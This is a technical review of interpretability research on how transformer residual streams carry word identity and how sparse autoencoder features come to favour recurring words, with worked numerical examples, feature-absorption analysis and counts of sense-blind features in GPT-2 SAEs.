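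A neuron can also add a word to the output that unrelated facts share. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Their first example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

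## How word identity passes through the residual stream

A neuron that adds "John" to the output does so by writing to the residual stream, where its contribution is added to those of every other neuron and attention head. The overlap experiments measured components one at a time, but many public SAEs break down the residual stream, so whether their features respond to shared words depends on the combined output of all those components.

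### The stream as a sum

Let $e$ be the embedding of the token at some position, and let $\mathrm{attn}_l$ and $\mathrm{mlp}_l$ be the outputs of the two components of layer $l$ at that position. After layer $L$, the residual stream there is

$$x_L = e + \sum_{l=0}^{L} \left(\mathrm{attn}_l + \mathrm{mlp}_l\right)$$

In GPT-2, $e$ also includes a vector for the token's position in the text. Each component takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input but adds its output to the unscaled stream, so the equation is exact.

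An SAE feature starts from a weighted sum of the entries of $x_L$. If $u$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and $b$ is its bias, the value before the ReLU, called the pre-activation, is

$$u \cdot x_L + b = u \cdot e + \sum_{l=0}^{L} \left(u \cdot \mathrm{attn}_l + u \cdot \mathrm{mlp}_l\right) + b$$

Every component has its own term, and this split is exact too. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a feature on the second layer of a model at the word "bank":

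| Term | Loan sentence | River sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "bank" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| MLP, layer 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| MLP, layer 1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Bias | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Pre-activation | 1.8 | −0.7 |

The feature is active in the loan sentence but not in the river sentence, where its pre-activation is negative. The embedding is the largest positive term, but it is the same in both sentences. Attention in layer 1 accounts for 2.1 of the total difference of 2.5. Comparing the sentences shows that the feature depends on the word's meaning as well as the word itself. Decomposing only the loan sentence would suggest that the feature responds mainly to the word.

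The embedding term acts as an adjustment to the bias for each word. For "bank" the adjusted bias is −1.0, so a moderate contribution from the context can activate the feature. If the embedding of "violin" contributed only 0.1, its adjusted bias would be −2.9, and the same contribution would not activate the feature. The adjustment is the same in every sentence with "bank", so it doesn't change Cohen's $d$ between the two meanings, at least before the ReLU. A feature can therefore depend heavily on a word without being sense-blind for it.

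### Why addition does not settle the question

Attention outputs and MLP activations both overlap more when inputs share a word than when they share a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this confound carries over to SAEs trained on the residual stream, because the stream sums attention and MLP outputs. Their conclusion may well be true, but it does not follow from the fact that the stream sums these outputs.

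Suppose each word has a direction $w$ and each meaning a direction $m$, all of them orthogonal unit vectors. At every word, attention writes $2w + m$ and the MLP writes $-2w + m$. If two sentences share a word but not its meaning, their attention outputs are $2w + m$ and $2w + m'$. The dot product is 4 and each output has a squared length of 5, so the cosine similarity is 0.8. If two sentences share only a meaning, the dot product is 1 and the similarity is 0.2. The MLP outputs give the same two similarities because the minus signs cancel. Each component therefore has a lexical contribution ratio of 0.6, but the two outputs sum to $2m$. For this sum, the similarity is 0 between sentences that share only the word and 1 between sentences that share only the meaning, so the ratio is −1.

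The missing information is in the products between different components. If attention and the MLP write $p$ and $q$ in one sentence and $p'$ and $q'$ in the other, then

$$(p + q)\cdot(p' + q') = p\cdot p' + q\cdot q' + p\cdot q' + q\cdot p'$$

Measuring each component separately gives information about the first two products on the right but not the last two. In the example, the four products for a shared word are 4, 4, −4 and −4.

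The same overlaps in the components are compatible with very different sums:

| Attention writes | MLP writes | Sum | Word only | Meaning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2w + m$ | $-2w + m$ | $2m$ | 0 | 1 |
| $2w + m$ | $2w + m$ | $4w + 2m$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $2w + m$ | $2w - m$ | $4w$ | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the components' word directions reinforce each other and their meaning directions cancel, so the confound is stronger in the stream than in either component. The inference works when the two components use entirely separate sets of directions, because their sum then has the same similarities as each component, 0.8 and 0.2.

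#### Neurons are not outputs

Ait Hou and Hwa measured the activations of the MLP's neurons, but the model multiplies these activations by the matrix $W_{out}$ before adding the result to the stream. In the smallest GPT-2, this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent patterns of neuron activity have no effect on the stream.

The multiplication can raise or lower overlap. The activations (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.36. Suppose the first neuron writes a direction $s$ and the other two both write a direction $t$, perpendicular to $s$. Both outputs are then $3s + 4t$, and their similarity is 1. If the third neuron writes $-t$ instead, the outputs are $3s + 4t$ and $3s - 4t$, with a similarity of −0.28. Nothing suggests that real models are this extreme, but we cannot infer how similar the outputs are from neuron overlap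 alone.

#### The embedding

Neither objection applies to the embedding, which reaches the stream without passing through any component. The components would have to cancel both their own word directions and the embedding's to remove a word from the stream. If the embedding adds $3w$ to the cancelling example, the stream is $3w + 2m$. Two sentences that share only the word then have a similarity of 9/13, or 0.69, compared with 0.31 for two that share only the meaning.

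This is a better argument for the conclusion than the one Ait Hou and Hwa give, and it applies to every transformer with a residual stream. Its importance at late layers is less clear. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of the residual stream vector increases from layer to layer. The embedding stays the same size, so its share of the vector shrinks even if no component cancels it.

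Ait Hou and Hwa also counted sense-blind features directly in residual-stream SAEs. This count is evidence about SAEs even if the inference from components fails.

### How components put a word together

The embedding of a whole-word token like "bank" already identifies the word. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, no single embedding identifies it, so the model's components have to assemble its identity from the pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies this process, mainly in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers.

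One experiment took English words that are normally a single token and split each in two. It measured "canonicity", the cosine similarity at layer 30 (counting from 0) between the residual stream at the second piece and the stream at the intact word. The split "po" + "or" reconstructs "poor" well, with a canonicity of 0.91, whereas "err" + "or" reaches only 0.48 for "error". Words with higher canonicity also led to more similar predictions. The most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases among the fifth of words with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

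Busigin and Pinter collected 6,409 pairs of words that share their last token, such as "poor" and "error", and 6,254 pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51). Each pair has one successful and one failed split. They used activation patching, copying one component's output at the second token from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word. The average similarity to that word was 0.43 without patching and 0.95 in the successful run, and they report the percentage of this gap that each patch closes.

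| Shared token | Example | Layer-1 attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "folder", "food" | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |
| Last | "poor", "error" | 53% | 28% (layer 2, its highest) |

When the last token is the same, the two runs are identical at that position until attention brings in information from the first token, so copying the attention output from one run to the other transfers the difference between "po" and "err". When the first token is the same, attention brings in almost the same content in both runs. Its outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so copying one over the other changes very little. The remaining difference comes from the last token itself, and the MLP turns it into a good or bad reconstruction.

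Patching detects only differences between two runs, so the 1% means that attention's contribution to "folder" and "food" is nearly the same, not that it is zero. The percentages for attention and the MLP cannot be added, because in a pair with a shared last token, the effect of the attention patch includes whatever the later MLPs do with the copied signal.

Most of the attention signal comes from three of the layer's heads. Patching all three closed 39% of the gap, while patching one of them alone closed 17% and patching the other two together closed only 7%. Their outputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. The similarity is tiny, but higher values went with better reconstruction. Setting the MLP output of layer 1 to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and canonicity recovered gradually as the output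 was scaled back up. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention passes on a weak signal specific to the first token, and that the MLP combines this signal with the last token.

On a measure adapted to both cases, the same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but 6.2% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is not just what attention does between any two neighbouring tokens. In longer words, the middle pieces help relay the signal. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions, canonicity fell by up to 9% in words of three pieces and up to 21% in words of five.

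Both stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, took five to ten. An SAE on an early layer of such a model may therefore have features for word pieces, while an SAE on a later layer has features for whole words.

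These results show that attention and MLP outputs can reinforce each other in building up a word. They are weaker evidence about the balance between word and meaning, because the stream at the intact word "poor" contains both its identity and its meaning, and canonicity compares the whole vector. Busigin and Pinter also presented the words without a sentence in their main experiments, so no context could separate one meaning from another.

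### Do early layers erase tokens?

There is some sign that models remove token information in practice, so cancellation may be more than a theoretical possibility. A 2024 paper on "token erasure" by Feucht and colleagues, cited by Busigin and Pinter, found that in early layers the last position of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens.

Cancellation would produce this kind of result, but the result concerns pieces of words rather than whole words. Once a model has assembled "error", the piece "err" is of little further use, and erasing it may help the representation of the whole word stand out. The finding is therefore consistent with strong word identity in later layers. It would count against the inference of Ait Hou and Hwa only if models also erased whole-word tokens like "bank" once the context had settled their meaning.

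The fall in the ratio after the first layer could mean that components cancel the word, or just that they add so much else that the word matters less. The products between components should differ in the two cases. If components cancel the word, some of their outputs at "bank" should point away from the embedding of "bank", whereas if they only dilute it, the outputs should be roughly at right angles to the embedding.

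### Word features from one layer to the next

Another way to follow word identity is to compare SAEs trained on successive layers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for several models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, focusing mainly on single-token features. In GPT-2, most of these features are in layer 0.

They found the 50 directions that account for most of the variation among an SAE's decoder directions, then measured how much the spaces these directions span overlap between neighbouring layers. The score is the average cosine of the angles between the two spaces, which is 1 for identical spaces and 0 for spaces at right angles.

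| Model | Layer 0 to 1 | Layer 1 to 2 | Layer 2 to 3 | Average from layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Two random 50-dimensional spaces would have an alignment of about 0.22 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 0.13 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304. GPT-2's dictionaries for layers 0 and 1 are therefore hardly more similar than random ones by this measure. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 encodes the token's identity before attention mixes in information from other positions.

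The scores cover the entire dictionary, though, and well-aligned spaces don't guarantee that individual features are preserved. For example, if the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are rotated by 45 degrees, they still span the same plane, so the alignment is 1, but no rotated direction has a cosine above 0.71 with either original.

Cho and colleagues also matched individual features and found that they persisted more in Gemma 2 2B than in GPT-2, even though GPT-2's spaces were better aligned. Between layers 0 and 1, 86.8% of GPT-2's features and 82.8% of Gemma 2 2B's had no counterpart with a cosine above 0.3. In later layers, about 60 to 70% of GPT-2's features persisted, while fewer than 5% of Gemma 2 2B's features lacked a counterpart.

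Single-token features in GPT-2 persist from layer 0 to layer 1 better than other features, with a persistence score of 10.7 compared with 4.0. The score is the number of standard deviations by which a feature's similarity across layers exceeds that of random pairs. A high score is good evidence that the similarity isn't due to chance, but the directions may still differ substantially. Cho and colleagues report scores above 50 for other pairs. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, the standard deviation for those pairs must be about 0.02 or less. If that also holds between layers 0 and 1, a score of 10.7 corresponds to a cosine similarity at most about 0.2 above chance.

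The pairs with scores above 50 look more like persistent word features. Most consist of single-token features for names like "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", and the automatic descriptions at layers 5 and 6 refer to the same name. Cho and colleagues compared the descriptions by computer and found an average similarity of 0.68 for these pairs, against 0.16 for pairs with scores below 5.

The average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and the embedding of the token that activates it most was 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for others, and it decreased with depth. This is consistent with the idea that single-token features mostly pick up the embedding as it passes along the stream, but doesn't prove it, because the embedding's contribution to a feature depends on the encoder row $u$, which can differ from the decoder direction. Splitting the pre-activation into its terms would settle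 the question.

### When a feature stops but the information continues

SAEs trained on separate layers can differ simply because training produced different dictionaries. Lawson and colleagues avoided this problem by training one SAE on all layers. They treated each layer's residual stream vector as a separate training example, so each feature has the same encoder row and direction at every layer. They did this mainly for Pythia models.

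Across ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for any single token, a feature was typically active at only one. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on at the following layers, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote.

To measure the difference, they treated a feature's activations as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 for one token and, equally strongly, only at layer 6 for another. Its variance is 0 for each token but 4 for the two combined. If the feature were equally active at both layers for both tokens, the variance would be 4 either way. In the Pythia models, a feature's variance for a single token was on the order of 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The variance over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features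 pooled together. Individual features are thus active at many layers, but seldom at many layers for the same token.

The stream itself changes much less abruptly. Lawson and colleagues found that cosine similarities between neighbouring layers were relatively high and increased with model size. They also tried to correct for gradual changes in how the stream represents information by first translating each layer's vector into a form closer to the final layer's. With this correction, the activity for a single token spread out somewhat more, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

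A feature can switch off even though everything it responds to is still in the residual stream. This SAE keeps only the 32 largest activations at each layer, so a word feature may disappear because other features now have larger activations. The SAE also scales every vector to the same length. Suppose the stream's component along the "bank" direction has length 3 at both an early and a later layer, while the length of the whole vector grows from 5 to 15. After scaling, the component's share of the vector's length falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though no part of the model has removed it.

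Information can also move to a different direction. If a later component writes $-w_1 + w_2$, where $w_1$ is the old direction for "bank" and $w_2$ is a new one, a feature that reads $w_1$ stops activating and another feature may activate instead. A probe trained at each layer would identify the word equally well before and after the change. Conversely, a feature can stay active across many layers for different reasons, so its persistence doesn't guarantee that the same information persists.

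*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to study the first of these cases. It fits a linear map plus a constant from the stream at one layer to the stream at a later one, then trains the later SAE on what the map fails to predict. The map accounted for a large share of the later layer's variance in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, though in Gemma the share fell as the layers got further apart. The map can follow information that the later layer represents along a different direction, which a comparison of individual features would count as lost. SAEs trained this way also had fewer near-duplicate directions in their dictionaries.

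Poduval and colleagues did not study word identity, and applying their split to it would require care, because the map may predict information that the stream did not carry forward. If an MLP detects "bank" and writes a new copy of the word, the map may predict that copy from the earlier layer, where "bank" was also present. The prediction error contains new information that the map could not predict, but it may omit newly written information that repeats what was already there.

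Lawson and colleagues did not separate word features from others either. Their average covers all features, so word features could be unusually persistent, as the results on names suggest, or as short-lived as the rest.

### Tracing one feature to its sources

For a single feature in a single text, the split by component shows which outputs contributed to its activation. Kissane and colleagues worked out a more detailed version for attention. They trained their SAEs on the outputs of all heads in a layer, joined into one vector before the matrix that mixes them. The feature's encoder row therefore falls into one slice $u_h$ for each head $h$, and the pre-activation, leaving out the bias, is

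$$\sum_h u_h \cdot z_h = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\,(u_h \cdot v^h_j)$$

where $z_h$ is the head's output at position $i$, $v^h_j$ is the vector the head takes from position $j$, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to that position. The left side attributes the activation to heads, and the right side attributes it further to the earlier tokens that the heads drew on.

One of their examples, from a two-layer model, is a feature that is active on any token that came before "board" earlier in the text, and makes "board" more likely as the next token. In "blackboard: shared black", it is active at the second "black". To test this description, they wrote a simple rule that flags all such repetitions. Strong activations matched the rule closely. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases that the rule flagged but the feature missed, often because a different repetition made another word more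 likely.

A feature can depend on a word that is not at the position where the feature is active. For example, a feature for "board" as the next token could depend on an earlier "board" and have "black", "card" and "key" as its strongest examples. These words share neither a written form nor an obvious meaning, so a check for shared tokens at the active position would find nothing. Splitting the activation by source position could reveal the common element, because it shows how much came from the earlier "board". Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features, each for a particular next token.

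They also inspected the top ten features for each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. In layers 0 to 3, most were for single tokens, pairs of tokens and similar patterns, while the middle layers had more abstract features. Attention outputs therefore also include word features, but this inspection was qualitative and does not show how those features combine with the MLP's.

The split by source position treats the attention weights as given, so it shows what a head carried over from "board" but not why the head attended to that position. Kissane and colleagues can extend the split through earlier attention layers if they also hold the rescaling of the stream fixed, but not through an MLP, because the contributions are no longer additive there.

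For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1.5 and receives a contribution of 1 from the word and 1 from the context. Its activation is 0.5, but removing either contribution reduces it to zero, so there is no unique way to divide the activation between them. Researchers often approximate an MLP linearly using its derivative at one input, which makes it additive again, but the approximation may fail for inputs that differ much from that one.

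### What a direct test would measure

One could test this directly by using the same four kinds of sentence pair as Ait Hou and Hwa, but recording what enters the stream: the embedding, each attention output and each MLP output after multiplication by $W_{out}$. One would then compute, at every layer, the products within each component and between different components. For pairs that share only the word, negative products between components would indicate cancellation, and positive products would indicate reinforcement. Pairs with nothing in common would provide a baseline, since outputs can have a constant part unrelated to either word.

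The next step would be to split the pre-activations of residual-stream features in the same way. For a feature that is active at "bank", one could average each contribution over loan sentences, river sentences and sentences with "lender". A contribution that is high for both uses of "bank" but low for "lender" comes from the word, while one that is high for "lender" and for "bank" in loan sentences comes from the meaning. This would also show whether a sense-blind feature gets its word information from the embedding alone or from components that write it again.

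Researchers would then have to confirm the result with an intervention. They could replace the embedding of "bank" with that of "lender" in the stream that the SAE reads, while keeping every component's output fixed. Any change in the feature would come from the embedding's direct path. If they made the same replacement at the model's input and let all components recompute their outputs, the additional change would come from how the attention and MLP layers process the word. Running both tests at every layer would show how far into the model each path still affects the features.

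## Why a sparsity penalty can favour a recurring word

The residual stream may carry both a word and its meaning, but an SAE has to rebuild the stream from a few active features, so it loses some information. Ma and colleagues use a small mathematical model to argue that a sparsity penalty makes the SAE keep what is the same every time and discard what varies. If "wait" appears in most reasoning texts while the reasoning itself differs in each, the SAE would then be more likely to represent the word than the reasoning.

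### A steady cue and a changing remainder

Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. In the model, an activation recorded during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first term is the cue, which has the same direction and weight $a$ in every reasoning text. The second term represents everything that differs between texts, such as phrasing and the order of the steps. The random vector $g$ spreads evenly over the other $k-1$ directions, and each of its coordinates has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(k-1)$. We call the squared length of a vector its energy. The cue has energy $a^2$, and the second term has average energy $b^2$ for any $k$.

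The dictionary consists of exactly these $k$ directions, and the activations minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values. Because the directions are at right angles, this splits into a separate problem for each coordinate $x$ of $h$, which is to choose the $z$ that minimises

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

For a positive $x$, lowering $z$ slightly below $x$ reduces the penalty at a constant rate and at first adds almost nothing to the squared error. Their sum keeps falling until $z = x - \lambda/2$, where the derivative $2(z - x) + \lambda$ is zero. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that point is negative and the best choice is $z = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a coordinate of 0.25 shrinks to 0.15 and one of 0.08 becomes 0.

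The penalty thus shrinks large and small coordinates by the same 0.1. A cue with $a = 1$ keeps 0.9 of its size. With $b = 1$, the spread part has the same average energy, but a typical coordinate is only 0.1 over 100 directions and 0.03 over 900.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper limits how much energy the activations $z_2, \dots, z_k$ of the spread directions can recover on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

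Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $u$ is the threshold $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of a coordinate. Since $\varphi(u)$ is proportional to $e^{-u^2/2}$ and $u^2$ is proportional to the number of directions the variation spreads over, the bound falls exponentially with that number.

The proof also gives the exact value, $2b^2\left[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\varphi(u)\right]$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. The table below shows the results for $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Its last column gives the energy the same active coordinates would have if nothing were subtracted from them.

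| Spread directions | $u$ | Active on average | Bound | Exact energy | Without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 32 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 2 | 18 | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.26 |
| 900 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |

The bound is loose, at about three, five and seven times the exact energy. With 41 directions or fewer, it exceeds 1, the spread part's initial energy. The argument still holds because the actual loss is greater than the bound guarantees.

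The last column matters more in practice. With 100 directions, the coordinates above the threshold hold 80% of the energy, but subtracting 0.1 from each leaves 15%. Most of the loss in that row therefore comes from this shrinkage, which a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold would avoid. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Ma and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 use JumpReLU, so the L1 figures do not apply to them directly.

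The model also allows negative activations, which a real SAE does not, and this difference has the opposite effect. With the same dictionary, an SAE would recover only half the energy of the spread part.

### The TopK version

An appendix to the paper has a similar result for TopK. The cue loses nothing as long as it is among the $K$ largest coordinates. With $a = b = 1$ and 100 spread directions, the probability that even one spread coordinate exceeds the cue is below $10^{-19}$. The average energy recovered from the spread part is at most

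$$b^2\,\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln\left(2(k-1)\right) + 2\right)$$

For $K = 10$ and 900 spread directions, the bound is 0.19. This bound is loose too, because the cue takes one of the ten places and the nine largest of 900 normal coordinates hold only about 0.08 of the energy. For 100 directions, the true fraction is about 0.4, but the bound is 1.26, which is useless because a fraction cannot exceed 1.

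Under TopK, the recovered share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of directions, much more slowly than the exponential fall under L1. TopK still favours the cue, but it can recover much of the variation if $K$ is not too small.

### From a cue to a word

In this model, $v_1$ need not represent a word. Because $g$ averages to zero, $a\,v_1$ is the average activation during reasoning, so the cue includes everything that reasoning texts have in common. If a language model represented "this is a step in an argument" along one steady direction with a weight of 1, that direction would keep 0.9 of its size, just as the word would. A word with a weight below 0.1 would shrink to zero.

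The SAE recovers little of the spread part partly because that part's variation is perfectly even across the 900 directions. If half of its energy lay in just five of them, the typical coordinate in those five would be 0.32, well above the threshold, and the SAE would recover a total energy of about 0.29 instead of 0.0004. Reasoning texts probably differ more in some respects than in others, so the even case is close to the worst one.

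Experiments are needed to show whether the steadiest direction usually belongs to a word. Words have an advantage because a token has the same embedding in every sentence. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), which also links SAE features to frequent token sequences in the training text, compares residual stream vectors from longer inputs with those from single tokens. The cosine similarity to the closest single token was very high in all models and at all layers, and the last token of the input was often nearly the closest. Some of that similarity may come from a component that all activations share, so the last token's rank is better evidence than the size of the cosine.

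Ma and colleagues themselves present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments, in which they insert typical tokens into text without reasoning.

### What happens when the dictionary can change

The theorem takes the dictionary as given, but training has to learn one. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that, under an L1 penalty, adding directions between those already at right angles lowers the average loss, even though the original directions can already reconstruct every input.

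For example, if the activation is $v_2 + v_3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, two features with activations of 0.9 each give a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.36, for a loss of 0.38. A single feature for the direction halfway between $v_2$ and $v_3$, with an activation of 1.31, gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.26, for a loss of 0.27. A frequent combination of phrasings could therefore get its own feature and be preserved as well as a cue is.

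Covering all combinations in this way takes a lot of features, however. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a concept that occupies $d$ dimensions and an SAE that can use at most $m$ features for it at once, with $m$ smaller than $d$. If the inputs vary in every direction within the concept's subspace, at least over some range, the number of features needed grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-m)/m}$$

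where $t$ is the length of the activation and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. For 11 dimensions and one active feature, halving the error multiplies this lower bound by 1,024. A very large dictionary might thus break reasoning up into many narrow features rather than lose it. None of them would be active in all reasoning texts, so someone looking for a single "reasoning" feature would probably still find the cue first.

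These results concern the best possible activations or dictionaries, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial data made from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the directions. In every setting, fewer than 4% of the directions on average had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and the share of features active at once was 10 to 28 times higher than in the true data.

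Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the usual way on small batches, didn't recover all the directions either, although a third of them had only 128 features, too few to do so. About eight directions were active at once in these data, which is crowded for 64 dimensions, so SAEs trained on language models may do better. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat a proof about the minimum of a loss as a prediction about trained SAEs.

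### Feature absorption

A sparsity penalty can also cause a word feature to take over some of what a general feature would otherwise represent, when both features have a consistent meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this "feature absorption".

"A Is for Absorption" examines the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", at the word being spelled (here "dog"). In one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active there instead. A probe can still read the first letter of "short" from the residual stream, and the language model can still spell the word.

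Feature 1085 supplies the "starts with S" part at "short". The cosine between its direction and the probe's "starts with S" direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But its activation at "short" is about five times feature 6510's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting feature 1085 to zero lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, far more than setting any other feature to zero. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before setting it to zero.

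#### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short". Since "short" starts with S, $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. An SAE with one feature for each direction therefore needs two active features at "short". If the "short" feature has the direction $f_1 + f_2$ instead, the "starts with S" feature can be off at that word and the reconstruction is just as good.

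Suppose that 20% of inputs contain only $f_1$ and 5% contain both features, each with strength 1. The activations sum to an average of 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. The proof by Chanin and colleagues relies on this reduction, but it lets the combined direction have a length of $\sqrt{2}$. If every direction must have length one, as is usual, the combined feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The average with absorption is then 0.27, so absorption still lowers the loss, but by less.

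Small trained SAEs behaved this way. With four independent concepts in 50 dimensions, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's feature stopped activating whenever the specific concept was present.

Absorption was only partial when the data were less tidy. When the strength of the general concept varied, its feature still fired on "short"-like inputs, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the activation was 0.67. Absorption also appeared in an SAE with a TopK-type rule, where absorbing one feature frees a place for another.

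*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, states that, in general, training encourages absorption whenever one concept implies another. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links this kind of hierarchy to partial minima, where changing the encoder or decoder alone brings no improvement. In its example, one feature represents border collies and another represents the other three dog breeds in the data.

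Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature dominates. They also counted only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention then moves information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablation at the word has little effect.

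#### Gaps in a general feature

"Starts with S" is a fact about spelling, so the example shows one lexical feature taking over from another. Dalili and Mahdavi also measured absorption for families of concepts in GPT-2. They found less absorption with an SAE variant whose features are groups of directions that activate together, though its reconstructions were worse.

The same thing could happen to a "banking" feature. "Loan" nearly always implies finance, so a feature for that word could absorb the banking direction and leave the general feature inactive at "loan". "Bank" is less likely to cause such a gap because it also occurs in texts about rivers. A researcher who sees the banking feature fail to activate on a sentence about loans might conclude that it responds only to certain words, when it actually represents the concept and the "loan" feature has replaced it at that word. The "loan"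 feature would also carry banking information that its label doesn't mention, so setting it to zero would remove some of that information too.

Ma and colleagues distinguish their mechanism from absorption because theirs needs no hierarchy between concepts. It also typically produces a different error. A feature for the cue "wait" activates in texts without any reasoning, so labelling it a reasoning feature is wrong. With absorption, a feature fails to activate on some examples that fit its otherwise correct label.

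Chanin and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps without ablation, so it works at every layer. The method is to train a probe for the concept, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the activation's component along the probe direction. If the general feature is inactive and a word feature contributes most of that component, the word feature has absorbed the concept. Several features can also absorb a concept jointly, each contributing a small part, so their contributions have to be added up. The SAE has failed to reconstruct most of that information only if all active features together contribute little of the component.

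## Counts of word-level features in trained autoencoders

If representing recurring words reduces an SAE's loss, trained SAEs should have many word features, and researchers saw them from the start. In one of the first residual-stream SAEs, from 2023, most features responded to a single word or to a few words with similar uses, such as "not" and the "'t" in "don't". Others responded to a token only in a particular context, like the many features for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found.

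Those were impressions from browsing features. Three later papers give counts, which range from about 0.1% to 76% of the features considered, at least partly because each paper counted something different.

### Sense-blind features

Ait Hou and Hwa extended their study of neurons to public SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream. For each of their 407 polysemous words, they selected the features active in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of its two meanings. A feature was sense-blind for the word if it was active for both meanings and Cohen's $d$ between them was below 0.5. The table shows the average numbers per word for two dictionaries, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, and the ratio of these averages.

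| Layer | 32k: blind / active | Ratio | Reported share | 128k: blind / active | Ratio | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 / 33.6 | 31.0% | 31.7% | 9.8 / 31.5 | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 / 27.8 | 26.6% | 29.1% | 7.6 / 26.4 | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 4.3 / 21.3 | 20.2% | 24.1% | 4.4 / 20.0 | 22.0% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 2.7 / 18.6 | 14.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 / 15.2 | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 3.9 / 18.4 | 21.2% | 28.9% | 2.9 / 15.2 | 19.1% | 25.9% |

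Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the GPT-2 result as 18 to 32%, which is the range for the smaller dictionary. The range for the larger dictionary is 22 to 33%. For Pythia-410M, with SAEs of about 65,000 features, they report 19 to 36%.

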